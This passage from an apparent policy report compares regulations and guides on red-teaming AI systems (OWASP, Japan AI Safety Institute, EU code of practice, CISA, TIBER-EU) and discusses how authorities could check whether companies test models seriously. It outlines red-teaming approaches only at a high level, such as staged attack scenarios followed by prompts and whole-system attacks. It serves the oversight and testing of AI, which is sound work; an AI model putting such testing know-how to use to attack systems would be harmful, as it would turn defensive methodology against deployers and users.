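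A team could complete all eight phases without deciding whom it was imitating. Another guide, OWASP's *AI security testing*, is more explicit about the attacker because it includes threat actors in the threat modeling that comes before the attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also combines structure with probing by having testers develop attack scenarios, try individual prompts, and then attack the whole system.

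| Rule or guide | Is it binding? | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| TIBER-EU and the Digital Operational Resilience Act | The act is, for selected financial institutions | Emulation, with room for a forward-looking scenario |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Open-ended testing, by testers at least as capable as realistic misusers |
| 2023 US presidential order | Revoked | Search for flaws of any kind |
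| CISA | Guidance | Methods from software testing, with no clear preference |
| OWASP's manual | Guidance | Staged attack, with no requirement to copy a particular attacker |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Guidance | Attack scenarios, then prompts, then the whole system |

Authorities can check an emulation exercise fairly easily by comparing the team's attacks with the threat report they were based on. Open-ended testing is harder to check, because a company could let a few employees chat with a model for an afternoon and claim to have searched for unexpected behavior. Some companies may do only the minimum required. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. Minimal efforts would be easier to recognize if companies had to disclose their testers'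 instructions, hours and expertise.
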